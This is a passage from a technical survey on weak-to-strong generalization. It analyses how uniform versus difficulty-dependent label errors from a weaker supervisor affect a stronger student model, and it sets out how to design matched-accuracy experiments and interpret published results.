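The number of labels needed therefore grows as 1/(2p − 1)². For a 5% risk, the formula gives 30 labels when p is 0.75 and 513 when p is 0.56, about 17 times as many. When p is 0.51, it gives 625 times as many as at 0.75. The formula is a bound that overestimates the number needed. An exact calculation gives 9 labels for p = 0.75 and about 185 for p = 0.56, a ratio of roughly 20.

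The same factor applies when a student pools labels from similar items instead of collecting several for one item. Cannings and colleagues found that uniform noise with error rate ρ multiplies the variance part of a nearest-neighbour classifier's excess error by 1/(1 − 2ρ)² in large samples, which is the same factor because 1 − 2ρ equals 2p − 1. The variance part is 4 times as large with 25% errors as with correct labels, and 69 times as large with 44% errors. The noise does not change the other main part of the excess error, which comes from slight differences between neighbouring items.

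How widely the student can pool labels therefore matters as much as how many there are. Suppose the hard items fall into 30 topics, each with its own rule and 11 labels. If the student follows the majority within each topic, it learns the right rule for about 97% of topics when 25% of the labels are wrong, but for only 66% when 44% are wrong. Uniform noise at 25% would therefore make the student look much better than it would be with a real supervisor who mislabels 44% of hard items, even if no hard item is more likely to be labeled wrong than right. If one rule covered all 30 topics, the 330 labels would be enough to find it almost every time at either error rate.

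The formula also assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If they share a misconception, 500 labels may contain little more information than a few. The value of (2p − 1)² is the same for p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, so a student becomes confident of the wrong answer on a reversed item as quickly as it becomes confident of the right answer on an equally noisy ordinary item.

### Correcting wrong labels from similar items

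A small model used as a supervisor doesn't make independent mistakes. It gives the same item the same label every time, so having it relabel an item would not correct a mistake. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can still correct such a supervisor. In their set-up, both the correct answer and the supervisor's label are fixed for each item, and the supervisor may leave some items unlabeled.

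Lang and colleagues' argument relies on neighbourhoods, such as a sentence and its fluent paraphrases. They assume that items with wrong labels have many neighbours with correct labels, which they call expansion, and that the student is robust, meaning that it usually gives neighbouring items the same answer. A student that copies a wrong label will then tend to be wrong on the correctly labelled neighbours too, which increases its disagreement with the labels. Training penalizes that disagreement, so the student does better by ignoring the wrong label.

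For a group of items with the same correct answer, let α be the share of wrong labels, D the student's disagreement with the labels, and c the strength of the expansion. For a fully robust student, the bound is

student error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2)

Without expansion (c = 0), the bound is just the obvious D + α. If α and D are both 25%, then c = 1 guarantees an error of at most 12.5%, half the supervisor's. With c = 0.5, the bound rises to about 31%, so the student might not improve on its supervisor. The bound is looser still for a student that is not fully robust.

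The proof requires that fewer than half of the labels in each group are wrong, that the student fits the labels fairly well, and that expansion holds for the sets of items on which a student of this type could be right or wrong. Lang and colleagues tried to measure expansion in a text-classification test. In one class, 11% of the labels were wrong, the measured expansion was 0.85, and the worst of five students was wrong on 4% of the items. In the other class, 33% of the labels were wrong, the measured expansion was 0.50, and the worst student was wrong on 35% of the items. The pattern fits the theory, but the two classes differed in both error rate and expansion, so the test cannot separate their effects.

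The reversed supervisor in the worked example can satisfy the requirement on α, because its overall error rate within the "yes" items and within the "no" items may be only 25%. Whether the student corrects its errors depends on how the hard items relate to the easy ones. If each hard item closely resembles correctly labeled easy items, the student has a reason to reject the wrong labels. If the hard items form a separate cluster, the student can copy the supervisor's mistakes there without losing agreement elsewhere. Uniform noise avoids this problem because it scatters wrong labels among right ones, so nearly every mislabeled item is similar to some correctly labeled items.

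Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for items that have no label. A robust student can get such an item right if the item has enough correctly labeled neighbours, although the tighter version of the proof also assumes that it has a proportionate number of wrongly labeled ones. This gives a theoretical reason to train only on items the supervisor can judge, since a student may be able to extend what it learns to the hard items left out.

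Here too, the result depends on the student. Lang and colleagues consider a crude supervisor that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by giving weight only to those two words. It then copies every mistake and learns nothing about other documents. A simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents sentences by meaning, improves on the labels and does reasonably well on documents that contain neither word.

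### Items that are both easy and hard

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) suppose that an item may contain an easy pattern, which both the supervisor and the student can use, a hard pattern, which only the student can use, or both. The supervisor labels items with the easy pattern reliably, but its labels are very unreliable on items with only the hard pattern. In their account, items with both patterns can connect easy items to hard ones.

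The student can learn the hard pattern from overlapping items, which contain both the easy and the hard pattern. For example, a nurse might diagnose an illness from an obvious rash, while a model could also detect it from a subtle combination of blood values. Among patients with both signs, the nurse's labels are mostly right, so the model can learn which blood values go with the illness. It can then diagnose patients who have no rash, even though the nurse's labels for those patients are poor.

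The number of overlapping items, rather than the size of the dataset, limits learning here. In a synthetic test, Shin and colleagues found that with very few overlapping items, the student learned the hard pattern poorly and could get worse on easy items. As the share of overlapping items rose, its accuracy improved sharply and eventually approached that of a student trained on correct labels.

Shin and colleagues also adapt the expansion argument to this setting. Let ε₂ be the supervisor's error rate on items with only the hard pattern, and D the student's disagreement with the supervisor on those items. If the student is robust and agrees with the correct labels on overlapping items, its error on the hard-only items is at most D + ε₂(1 − 2c), where c measures how well the correctly labeled overlapping items connect to the wrongly labeled hard ones. If the supervisor guesses on the hard-only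 items, ε₂ is 0.5, and D is also 0.5 for a perfect student. The bound is then zero when c = 1, but 0.5 when c = 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

The theory simplifies by assuming that features divide cleanly into easy and hard ones, that the supervisor cannot use the hard ones at all, and that the supervisor is far more accurate on items with the easy pattern than on the rest. Human errors may not fit these assumptions. A person who half understands a hard pattern might apply it wrongly on items that contain both patterns too, and the student would then lose the reliable labels it needs.

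Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show that ordinary training can produce this result, at least for small networks on artificial data. Their supervisor is a linear network that, like the coin-flip supervisor, is right half the time on items with only hard signals. Their student is a two-layer network that could in principle get every item right. They prove that, with enough data, gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its training error) can bring the student close to zero error on new items. So a student trained on coin-flip labels for hard items can do better than the 85% in the worked example.

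Their proof assumes that items with both easy and hard signals greatly outnumber items with only hard signals. That assumption probably becomes less realistic as AI systems take on work that people cannot judge, because fewer hard items would then contain anything a person could recognize.

Oh and colleagues also found that training length can matter. When data was abundant, the student reached near-zero error on new items early on, while it still disagreed with many of the supervisor's labels. When they continued training until the student fitted every label, including the wrong ones, its error on new items rose to nearly the supervisor's level.

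### Errors the student can represent

*Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an exact form of the earlier point that a student copies only the errors it can represent. The result is for a student that measures error by squared distance and combines a fixed set of features in a linear way. Any supervisor's error then splits into a part that some combination of the features can reproduce and a part that none can. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. Its average squared error is

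student error = A + inherited part of the supervisor's error

where A is the error that the student would have with correct labels.

In one example, A is 2 and the supervisors' average squared error is 5, the sum of components of size 4 and 1. A student that can represent only the small component filters out the large one, so its error is 2 + 1 = 3. A student that can represent only the large component inherits it, so its error is 2 + 4 = 6, higher than its supervisors' error. With squared error in place of accuracy, the PGR formula gives (5 − 3) / (5 − 2), or about 0.67, for the first student and (5 − 6) / (5 − 2), or about −0.33, for the second.

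In a synthetic experiment in the same paper, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to a student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all the directions in which a supervisor could be wrong, but 0.34 when errors were structured. This suggests that accuracy is a poorer guide to a supervisor's value when the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, although evenly spread errors are not quite the same as uniform label noise.

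*Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two situations with identical items, labels and trained students, where only the unknown correct answers differ. Training on one supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. No method can reliably tell the two situations apart without some correct labels, however many unlabeled items it has.

The theory may understate the danger for large students. As a student becomes able to represent more patterns, A falls, but the inherited part of the supervisor's error stays the same or grows. A student that could represent everything would reproduce the supervisor exactly. A large language model can probably represent many typical human mistakes, including those people make only on hard items. This is the imitation problem that Burns and colleagues raised.

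However, the result covers only linear students under squared loss, which can be above zero even when every answer is correct. If labels are +1 and −1 and 25% are flipped at random, the average label on each item is half its correct value. A student that learned these averages would have a squared error of 0.25 on every item and still give the right answer each time.

### When errors on hard items cost less

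In the worked example, hard items are hard for the supervisor but not for the student. If they are ambiguous for the student too, uniform noise may be the harsher condition. If the student could only guess on the hard items even with correct labels, its ceiling would be 85% instead of 100%. With the coin-flip supervisor, the student would reach that ceiling, a PGR of 1, because it would lose nothing it could have learned.

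With unlimited labels, uniform noise would also give a PGR of 1. But the uniform supervisor is wrong on 25% of easy items, compared with 14.3% for the coin-flip supervisor. By the 1/(2p − 1)² rule, the student needs about twice as many labels from the uniform supervisor to learn the easy items equally well. An experiment that replaced the coin-flip supervisor with uniform noise would, if anything, understate success.

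Errors on ambiguous items can even help the student. Suppose that, given everything visible in an item, the correct label has a 60% chance of being "yes", so the student's best policy is to answer "yes". With 25% uniform noise, only 55% of the labels for such items would be "yes". Now suppose a supervisor leans towards the likelier answer, mislabelling 15% of these items when the correct label is "yes" and 35% when it is "no". This supervisor is wrong 23% of the time, but 65% of the resulting labels are "yes", so the student can learn the best policy more easily than from correct labels.

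Cannings and colleagues derive the size of this effect for a nearest-neighbour classifier in large samples. Compared with training on correct labels, its excess error changes by a factor of

(1 − 2g + g′)^(−8/(d + 4))

Here d is the number of features, which must be at least five, and g is the error rate on perfectly balanced items. The term g′ is how fast the chance of mislabeling an item rises as the item looks more like the other class. With five features and g = 0.25, uniform noise (g′ = 0) raises the excess error by about 85%. A supervisor like the one just described (g′ = 1) lowers it by about 30%. Both figures apply when the experimenter adjusts k to suit the noise.

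This argument applies only where the items that are hard for the supervisor are also hard for the student. It may well apply to some human preference data, where two answers are about equally good and raters choose almost at random. It does not apply to a subtle bug that a person would miss but a stronger model could find. A student that learned to overlook such a bug would lose an ability that correct labels could have brought out.

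## Designing a comparison at equal accuracy

Uniform noise can make a student look better or worse than it would with human labels, depending on the task, so experimenters have to measure the effect. In a matched-accuracy comparison, they train the same student on sets of labels that have the same overall error rate but differ in which items are wrong. One set has uniform noise, and another has errors that become more common as items get harder. A third can come from a small model, whose accuracy then sets the target for the other two. The procedure has six steps:

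1. Choose a measure of difficulty and score every item with it.
2. Choose an error curve, such as the item response model with a given discrimination and floor.
3. Find the position of the curve (the ability θ) at which the average accuracy over these items equals the target.
4. Draw wrong labels from the curve, and draw the same number at random for the set with uniform noise.
5. Train a fresh copy of the student on each set, with the same items and settings.
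6. Report accuracy and PGR for each band of difficulty as well as overall.

### Calibrating the error curve

In a small example, five yes-or-no items have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the curve has a discrimination of 1 and a floor of 0.5, and the target accuracy is 80%. The supervisor's average accuracy over the five items is 75% at θ = 0 and 83.3% at θ = 1. Accuracy always rises with θ, so exactly one value in between gives 80%. Accuracy is 79.2% at θ = 0.5 and 80.1% at θ = 0.6, and θ = 0.59 is close enough to the target. A computer can find θ the same way for thousands of items and for any target between the floor and 100%.

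The table shows the share of wrong labels for this curve and for two curves with a lower floor. All of them average 20%.

| Difficulty | Uniform noise | Floor 0.5, a = 1, θ = 0.59 | Floor 0.3, a = 1, θ = 1.31 | Floor 0.3, a = 2, θ = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 20% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| −1 | 20% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 20% | 17.8% | 14.9% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 30.1% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
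| 2 | 20% | 40.2% | 46.6% | 60.1% |

A floor below one half does not guarantee reversed items. With a discrimination of 1, a supervisor with 80% overall accuracy still labels the hardest item correctly 53% of the time. Only the steeper curve reverses that item. An experimenter testing reversed items should therefore check the error rates that the calibrated curve produces. Since the evidence on people doesn't settle where the floor is, it makes sense to run one set in which every label is more likely to be right than wrong and another in which some items are reversed.

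If θ is chosen so that an item of average difficulty has 80% accuracy, θ is about 0.41 and the true average accuracy across items is only 78.4%. The label sets would then no longer match in accuracy.

The uniform-noise set can also miss its intended accuracy. *Strength from Weakness* (2020) compares a simulated labeller that was 90% accurate with a uniform-noise set that kept 90% of CIFAR-10 labels and replaced the rest with random classes. About one replacement in ten restored the original label, so the uniform-noise set was about 91% accurate. With yes-or-no items, half of the replacements would restore the right answer, so the error rate would be half what the experimenter intended.

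### Measures of difficulty

To draw conclusions about human supervisors, an experimenter needs to know which items are hard for people. Chess puzzles on lichess.org have an unusually direct measure of this, because each attempt counts as a game between the player and the puzzle, and the result changes both of their ratings under Elo, the system used to rate chess players. Elo ratings follow the same logistic curve as the simplest item response model, with about 174 points equal to one unit of difficulty, so they are easy to use in the formula. But Burns and colleagues point out that a puzzle's rating covers its whole sequence of moves, while their models predicted only the first. A puzzle with an obvious first move and a difficult fourth would be rated hard even though the models' part of it was easy.

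For their language tasks, which had no such ratings, Burns and colleagues measured an item's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that consistently labels it correctly. If, of four models ordered from smallest to largest, the first, third and fourth get an item right and the second gets it wrong, its difficulty is the third model's size. This measure is circular if the supervisor is a small model, and it is sensitive to chance. If the three smallest models answer a yes-or-no item independently at random and the largest answers correctly, the item has a one-in-eight chance of being placed in the easiest group.

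The strong ceiling model's confidence is easy to obtain, but it measures which items are hard for the student, and wrong labels on those items may do little damage. Low confidence can also mean that the item's original label is wrong. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, explain that a network has low confidence on hard images and on mislabelled ones, fits both poorly and learns both late. When an experimenter flips a yes-or-no label that was already wrong, the label becomes correct.

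A language model can also rank items by their difficulty for people. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the easier question in random pairs, then turned the results into Elo scores. The scores matched human difficulty levels better on mathematics than on some language tasks, and tended to be higher for longer questions. Some of these longer questions may have been easy for small models because the extra text provided more context.

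Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, tested this approach against the results of real examinees on two US medical licensing exams. They presented every pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the model changed its answer, which happened for 14% to 31% of pairs, depending on the model and exam. The best of six models reached a rank correlation with difficulty for examinees of 0.42 on one exam and 0.44 on the other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The same model reached 0.35 and 0.41 when it rated each item separately.

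Most of the models came close to their best result with 10 to 15 comparisons per item. For 1,000 items, that is at most 7,500 of the nearly 500,000 possible pairs. But the weakest model stayed at about 0.06 on the second exam no matter how many pairs it compared.

Finally, an experimenter can have many models answer the items and fit an item response model to the results. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, did this for six datasets, using the published answers of more than 4,000 models on each. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer such a fit to a simple failure rate because difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are. However, they use the simplest item response model, which loses that advantage if every model answers every item, because two items solved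 by the same number of models then get the same difficulty, whichever models solved them. The fit still helps when models answered different items, and it gives difficulties on the scale that the error curve needs.

That scale may be too narrow. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that language models vary less in ability than human examinees, which compresses the fitted difficulties and makes them unreliable for easy items. If the five difficulties above ran only from −1 to 1, the first curve, recalibrated to 80%, would mislabel the hardest item 32% of the time instead of 40%. The label errors would then be closer to uniform noise, which could explain a small difference between the students. Experimenters should therefore report the error rate in each band as well as the discrimination.

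### How far human and model difficulty agree

The measures agree only in part, and the extent depends heavily on the material.

| Material | Difficulty for people | Difficulty from models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced maths questions | Level on a competition standard | Fitted from 35 models' answers | 0.34 |
| Grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) | Number of reasoning steps | Fitted from 5,870 models' answers | 0.49 |
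| Competition maths problems (MATH) | Number of reasoning steps | Fitted from 4,437 models' answers | −0.08 |
| SAT maths | Category from student testing | Models' own estimates, average | 0.41 |
| US medical licensing exam | Examinees' results | Models' own estimates, average | 0.13 |

The first row comes from *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which also grouped its 2,000 questions by level and compared each level with the models' average accuracy on it. The rank correlation was −0.52, so accuracy tended to fall as the level rose, but far from steadily. The reported coefficients are consistent with ten levels, which would be very few data points. The 0.34 for individual questions is more relevant to an experimenter deciding which labels to flip. But it may not cleanly compare humans with models either, because language models may have assigned the levels by applying the human standard.

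The GSM8K and MATH figures are from Kordi and colleagues, who found little or no positive correlation for most of their human measures. Many of these measures were rough proxies such as question length, and neither question length nor the number of reasoning steps records people's mistakes. The results show that the usual proxies are poor substitutes for model difficulty, but they are weaker evidence about how often people and models fail on the same items.

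*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using difficulties from tests of real students. The last two rows of the table average the estimates of more than 20 models. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the student data, so agreement among models is not good evidence that their rankings reflect what people find difficult. Difficulties fitted from the models' answers matched the student data even less well than their estimates did. More capable models did not reliably give better estimates. Across four tests, GPT-5 averaged 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44.

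*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) similarly reports correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 between models' and people's chances of answering correctly on the best-matching set of reading questions, and weaker results elsewhere. On the medical exam, Xiong and colleagues got a correlation of 0.44 by having Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, rate each item once. That is well above the average in the table but leaves most of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

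A weak correlation between model difficulty and human difficulty can hide a real effect. If the two measures are roughly bell-shaped and have a correlation of 0.34, the hardest fifth of items on one measure are, on average, only about a third as extreme on the other. Label flips that follow model difficulty would then be spread fairly evenly across the items people find easy and hard. Even if such an experiment found no difference from uniform noise, human errors could still be harmful. A human measure of difficulty is therefore worth the extra cost, and a second measure can show whether the result depends on the first.

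### Drawing the wrong labels

An experimenter can flip each label with the probability given by the curve, or flip every label in a fixed group, such as the hardest 20% of items. Burns and colleagues used fixed groups. They flipped the labels of the longest questions, or of the items on which the ceiling model was least confident, until the accuracy matched a small model's. Because every label in the chosen group was wrong, this supervisor is much harsher than any in the table of error curves above, and closer to a worst case than to a typical person.

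Flipping labels by probability produces less extreme labels, but the total number of errors varies by chance. With 1,000 items and a 20% error rate, the actual rate typically differs from the target by about 1.3 percentage points. Fixing the number of flips in each difficulty band removes this variation. For the first curve above, with 200 items in each band, the experimenter would flip 7, 17, 36, 60 and 80 labels, chosen at random within each band, for a total of exactly 200. Repeating the experiment with several random draws shows how much the result depends on which items are mislabeled.

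Within a single run, the same labels should stay flipped throughout training. If the experimenter redraws the flips on every pass through the data, the student effectively receives several independent labels for each item, and random errors begin to cancel out. Errors don't cancel out this way when a person labels each item only once.

Soft labels can make the supervisor more accurate than intended. The first curve gives the hardest item a 60% chance of a correct label. If the experimenter turns this into a soft label with a probability of 0.6 on the correct answer, that label favors the correct answer, and so does every other label in the set. The supervisor is then effectively 100% accurate, and the student will probably do implausibly well on hard items. To avoid this, the experimenter should first draw a right or wrong label and then attach a confidence level to it. Comparing a small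 model's soft labels with randomly flipped hard labels is also unfair, because only the soft labels contain information about which items the supervisor found difficult. Using hard labels in every set removes that difference.

Errors on related items should also be correlated. Burns and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no items, keeping equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each question. If a question contributes one of each, a person who chooses the wrong answer mislabels both items. Flipping labels independently would often mark both answers correct or both incorrect, which someone picking a single answer would never do.

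### Class balance, length and stopping

Suppose 1,000 items are evenly split between "yes" and "no", but most of the hard ones are "no". An experimenter flips the labels of 200 items chosen by difficulty, and 160 of those are "no" items. The student's training set then has 620 "yes" labels and 380 "no" labels, whereas uniform flips would leave the two about equal. The student may learn to answer "yes" too often, which would lower its accuracy on "no" items even in the easiest band. Flipping equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels within each difficulty band prevents this. A supervisor who accepts wrong answers too readily also shifts the balance toward "yes", but that is a separate kind of error and should be tested with its own label set.

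An effect of length can also be mistaken for an effect of difficulty. If hard items are mostly long, the student may learn that labels on long items are reversed, a much simpler pattern than a person's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a small model's errors. An experimenter can check for this by choosing flips that give long and short items in the same band equal error rates. Another label set, with flips that depend only on length, would show how much damage length-based errors can do by themselves.

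The experimenter must also decide when to stop training without using the correct answers. In their language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped according to accuracy on held-out supervisor labels. Using the correct answers instead would have raised the PGR by about 10 percentage points. That PGR would be too high, because nobody supervising a model beyond human ability would have those answers. If some errors take longer to learn than others, stopping by the correct answers could also favour one label set over another.

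### Correct answers for the hardest test items

Difficulty-dependent errors matter most on the items where the answer key is also most likely to be wrong. If the key's errors are unrelated to anyone's answers, then on yes-or-no items they pull the accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling towards 50% by the same factor, so the PGR stays the same on average but becomes noisier.

Mistakes that the answer key shares with the supervisor are more serious. Suppose the key contains a common misconception on 10 of 100 hard items. A student that answers all 100 correctly will score 90, while one that repeats the misconception on those 10 and answers the rest correctly will score 100, so the test rewards copying human errors. An independent check, such as running programs against thorough tests, is safer than an answer key written by people with the same limits as the supervisor.

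Removing every test item with low model confidence is a poor solution because it would also remove correctly labelled hard items. Forouzesh and Thiran propose a different signal, the distance between an item and the centre of its labelled class in the network's internal representation, measured when the network fits half of its training labels. In their image tests, this distance rose with label noise but not with hardness. The distance could help select items for experts to recheck.

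### Accuracy and PGR by difficulty band

In the following invented results, 80% of the test items are easy and 20% are hard. Both supervisors are 80% accurate overall.

| Labels | Band | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-dependent | Easy | 85% | 95% | 97% | 0.83 |
| Difficulty-dependent | Hard | 60% | 55% | 90% | −0.17 |
| Difficulty-dependent | All | 80% | 87% | 95.6% | 0.45 |
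| Uniform noise | Easy | 80% | 95% | 97% | 0.88 |
| Uniform noise | Hard | 80% | 87% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Uniform noise | All | 80% | 93.4% | 95.6% | 0.86 |

With difficulty-dependent labels, the student is worse than its supervisor on hard items even though its overall PGR is 0.45. The overall PGR is an average of the PGRs on easy and hard items, each weighted by that group's share of the items times its accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling. Good results on easy items can therefore outweigh a failure on hard items, which matter most for supervising a stronger model.

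The two students are equally accurate on easy items, but their PGRs on those items differ because matching the supervisors' overall accuracy equalizes only the overall gap, not the gap within each band. Student accuracy is therefore a better measure than PGR for comparing label sets within a band.

The overall PGR, like average accuracy, depends on the mix of test items. If only 5% of test items were hard, the same student with difficulty-dependent labels would have an overall PGR of 0.72 instead of 0.45. Its supervisor would also be 83.75% accurate on the test, while the supervisor with uniform noise would still be 80% accurate, so the accuracies would no longer match. The training and test sets should therefore have the same mix, or the experimenter should reweight the test results. Sun and colleagues prove that in a more extreme case, where a model changes only within a range of difficulty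 that contains no test items, no number of repeated runs can reliably detect the change.

Narrower bands show more detail but contain fewer items. Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal bands, which would leave 100 items per band in a 1,000-item test. With 200 hard items, chance typically moves an accuracy near 55% by about 3.5 points, so the negative PGR in the table would not be convincing by itself. Reducing that variation to one point would take about 2,500 hard items. An experimenter can include extra hard items in the test and weight the bands by their original shares when calculating the overall score.

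A small gap makes the PGR even less stable. With 1,000 test items, chance typically moves a student's accuracy by about one point when it is near 87%, which changes the PGR by about 0.35 if the gap is 3 points. The problem is most likely in the easiest band, where a supervisor with difficulty-dependent errors may already match the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 98%, the ceiling 97% and the student 95%, the PGR is (95 − 98) / (97 − 98) = 3, although the student is the least accurate of the three. In such a band, it is better to report the accuracies with their margins of error and leave out the PGR.

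## Weak-to-strong experiments that change where the errors fall

Burns and colleagues ran early matched-accuracy comparisons in an appendix to their 2023 paper. They suspected that, of two equally capable students, the one better at imitating its supervisor would gain less from the supervisor's labels. To test this, they varied which labels were wrong and how easily a student could predict the mistakes.

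### Errors that the student can reproduce

The simplest experiment used SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal features, the numbers that represent each item inside the model. They then trained linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of these features, and left the model itself unchanged. The supervisor was a probe limited to the first k features. They trained it on 10,000 correctly labeled items and used it to give yes-or-no labels to another 13,000. They then trained students that could use more features on those labels.

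A student in this set-up can copy its supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. The students barely improved on their supervisors and agreed with them on test items much more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared many of the supervisors' mistakes. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the data was limited and the training method lightly penalized large weights.

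For comparison, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were exactly as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these randomly flipped labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. Both sets of labels had the same error rate, so the difference in results must come from the pattern of the errors.

The linear theory in *Accuracy Is Not Value* predicts this result. In that theory, a student's gain over its supervisor is the supervisor error that the student filters out, minus A, the error the student would have with correct labels. If the supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, the student filters out only the error from the part of the correct answer that its own features cannot express. That error equals A, so the gain is zero. The theory assumes squared loss and unlimited data, so it fits the SciQ probes only approximately.

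The students had useful features that their supervisors lacked, but these features did little to correct the labels. Having the right features is evidently not enough if the student can fit the labels just as well without them. Oh and colleagues proved a more hopeful result for small networks, where the student learns hard signals from items that also contain easy ones.

In a third condition, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. A student with all the features removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy roughly matched the supervisor's before the flips.

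A mixture like this can produce a misleading PGR. Suppose the original supervisor is 75% accurate and the experimenter flips 20% of its labels. The resulting labels are 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% accurate. If the student reaches 75% accuracy and the ceiling is 85%, the PGR is (75 − 65) / (85 − 65) = 0.5, although the student has corrected none of the original supervisor's mistakes. Human labels probably contain both careless slips and shared misconceptions, so a respectable PGR with human labels could also come entirely from correcting slips.

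### Six label sets with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues then finetuned whole models on their language datasets. For each dataset, they started from the correct labels and made five artificial label sets with the same error rate as a small model's labels.

| Label set | Which labels are wrong | What the paper's text reports |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | The ones the small model got wrong | The student often improves at first, then learns the errors |
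| Random | Randomly chosen items | The student generalizes well and often improves throughout training |
| Longest prompt | The longest items, by number of characters | The student learns the errors much faster than a small model's |
| Shortest prompt | The shortest items | No separate description |
| Ceiling model unsure | Items on which the ceiling model is least confident | No separate description |
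| Ceiling model confidently right | Items that the ceiling model gets right with most confidence | No separate description |

The PGR varied widely among these sets. The researchers plot it for each dataset but don't tabulate the values, and they single out only random noise as an error pattern that generalizes well. They report that plain finetuning gains more when errors are harder to imitate, and that the confidence loss can help even when errors are easy to imitate. They don't rank the other sets, so the experiment gives no figure for how much uniform noise overstates success.

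The set with wrong labels on items the ceiling model is unsure of comes closest to difficulty-dependent error. It still differs from human error because it is based on what the student finds difficult, and because every label in the chosen group is wrong. A student that can detect its own uncertainty could fit these labels by reversing its answer whenever it is unsure. It would not learn that rule from the labels of a person who is merely less reliable on hard items.

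Placing the errors on items that the student itself finds hard can also make them less harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 items, the supervisor is 70% accurate and the ceiling model is 90% accurate. The ceiling model gets 220 of its 300 least confident items right, and 680 of the other 700. If the wrong labels fall on those 300 items and a student learns to reverse the ceiling model's answers there, it gets 80 of them right and 760 right overall, a PGR of 0.3. If the wrong labels instead fall on 300 items that the ceiling model confidently gets right, a student that reverses its answers there gets none of them right and 600 right overall, a PGR of −0.5.

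Some items that are hard for people may be easy for a stronger model. Human errors on those items could resemble the "confidently right" set more than the "unsure" one, although people are unlikely to be wrong on exactly the items that are easiest for a model.

A small model probably also makes more mistakes on items it finds hard, so some of its label errors may depend on difficulty. But the comparison does not show how its error rate changes as items get harder for people or for the student.

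The two sets based on length could help separate difficulty from predictability. If long items tend to be harder, one set puts wrong labels mostly on hard items and the other mostly on easy ones, but the rule behind the errors is equally simple in both. A low PGR in both cases would suggest that the student is hurt mainly by errors it can easily predict, regardless of how hard the items are.

### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

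In the last experiment in the appendix, Burns and colleagues kept the small model's mistakes on the same items but made them trivial to predict. They added the small model's verdict to every prompt, with wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the small model perfectly just by repeating its verdict.

Plain finetuning gave an average PGR of 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, the average was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8. This average is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though the confidence loss recovered a meaningful part of the gap on several tasks.

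The supervisor's accuracy and the location of its errors stayed the same, so making errors easier to imitate can by itself remove nearly all of the gain. Moving errors onto hard items while holding accuracy fixed may also make the errors easier or harder to predict, and an experimenter would need to know which change caused a drop in PGR.

The experiment is an extreme version of the imitation problem, which could make published results overstate success even if small models and people were wrong on exactly the same items. A student that could predict a person's labels as easily as it reads them from a prompt would probably gain almost nothing from plain finetuning on them. Without the added sentence, however, a model has to infer the person's label from the question itself, which may be no easier than finding the right answer. People also disagree with one another and make mistakes that no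 model could predict. The near-zero PGR is therefore better treated as a worst case than as a forecast for human supervision.

### How students pick up errors during training

Burns and colleagues tracked how often students agreed with their labels during training. When a small model supplied the labels, students often learned the task first and then learned the small model's errors. When the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, students began learning the errors much sooner. When the errors were random, students often kept improving, because they learned the task from the labels but could not learn which labels were wrong.

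When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and began to fall well before it had gone through the training data once, so repeated exposure to the same items does not explain the decline. The student must have been learning a pattern in the errors that also applied to new items. Stopping training when accuracy against the correct answers was highest would have raised the PGR, compared with the end of training, by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and around 5 points in reward modelling.

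Oh and colleagues propose a mechanism for such a decline in their small networks. Once the student has learned the signals in correctly labeled items, those items have little further effect on training, but the mislabeled items that contain only hard signals still have a large effect because the student's answers disagree with their labels. Continued training on them can make the student "forget" signals it had already learned. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes, from theoretical bounds and experiments, that the student should not be trained too much on a weak supervisor's labels.

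Stopping according to agreement with the supervisor on held-out items works much better with uniform noise than with systematic error. If w is the supervisor's accuracy, s the student's accuracy and b the share of yes-or-no items on which both are wrong, then

agreement = w + s − 1 + 2b

Under uniform noise, the two make their mistakes independently, so b = (1 − w)(1 − s). With w = 0.7, agreement is 0.3 + 0.4s. Agreement rises with the student's accuracy, so both peak at the same point.

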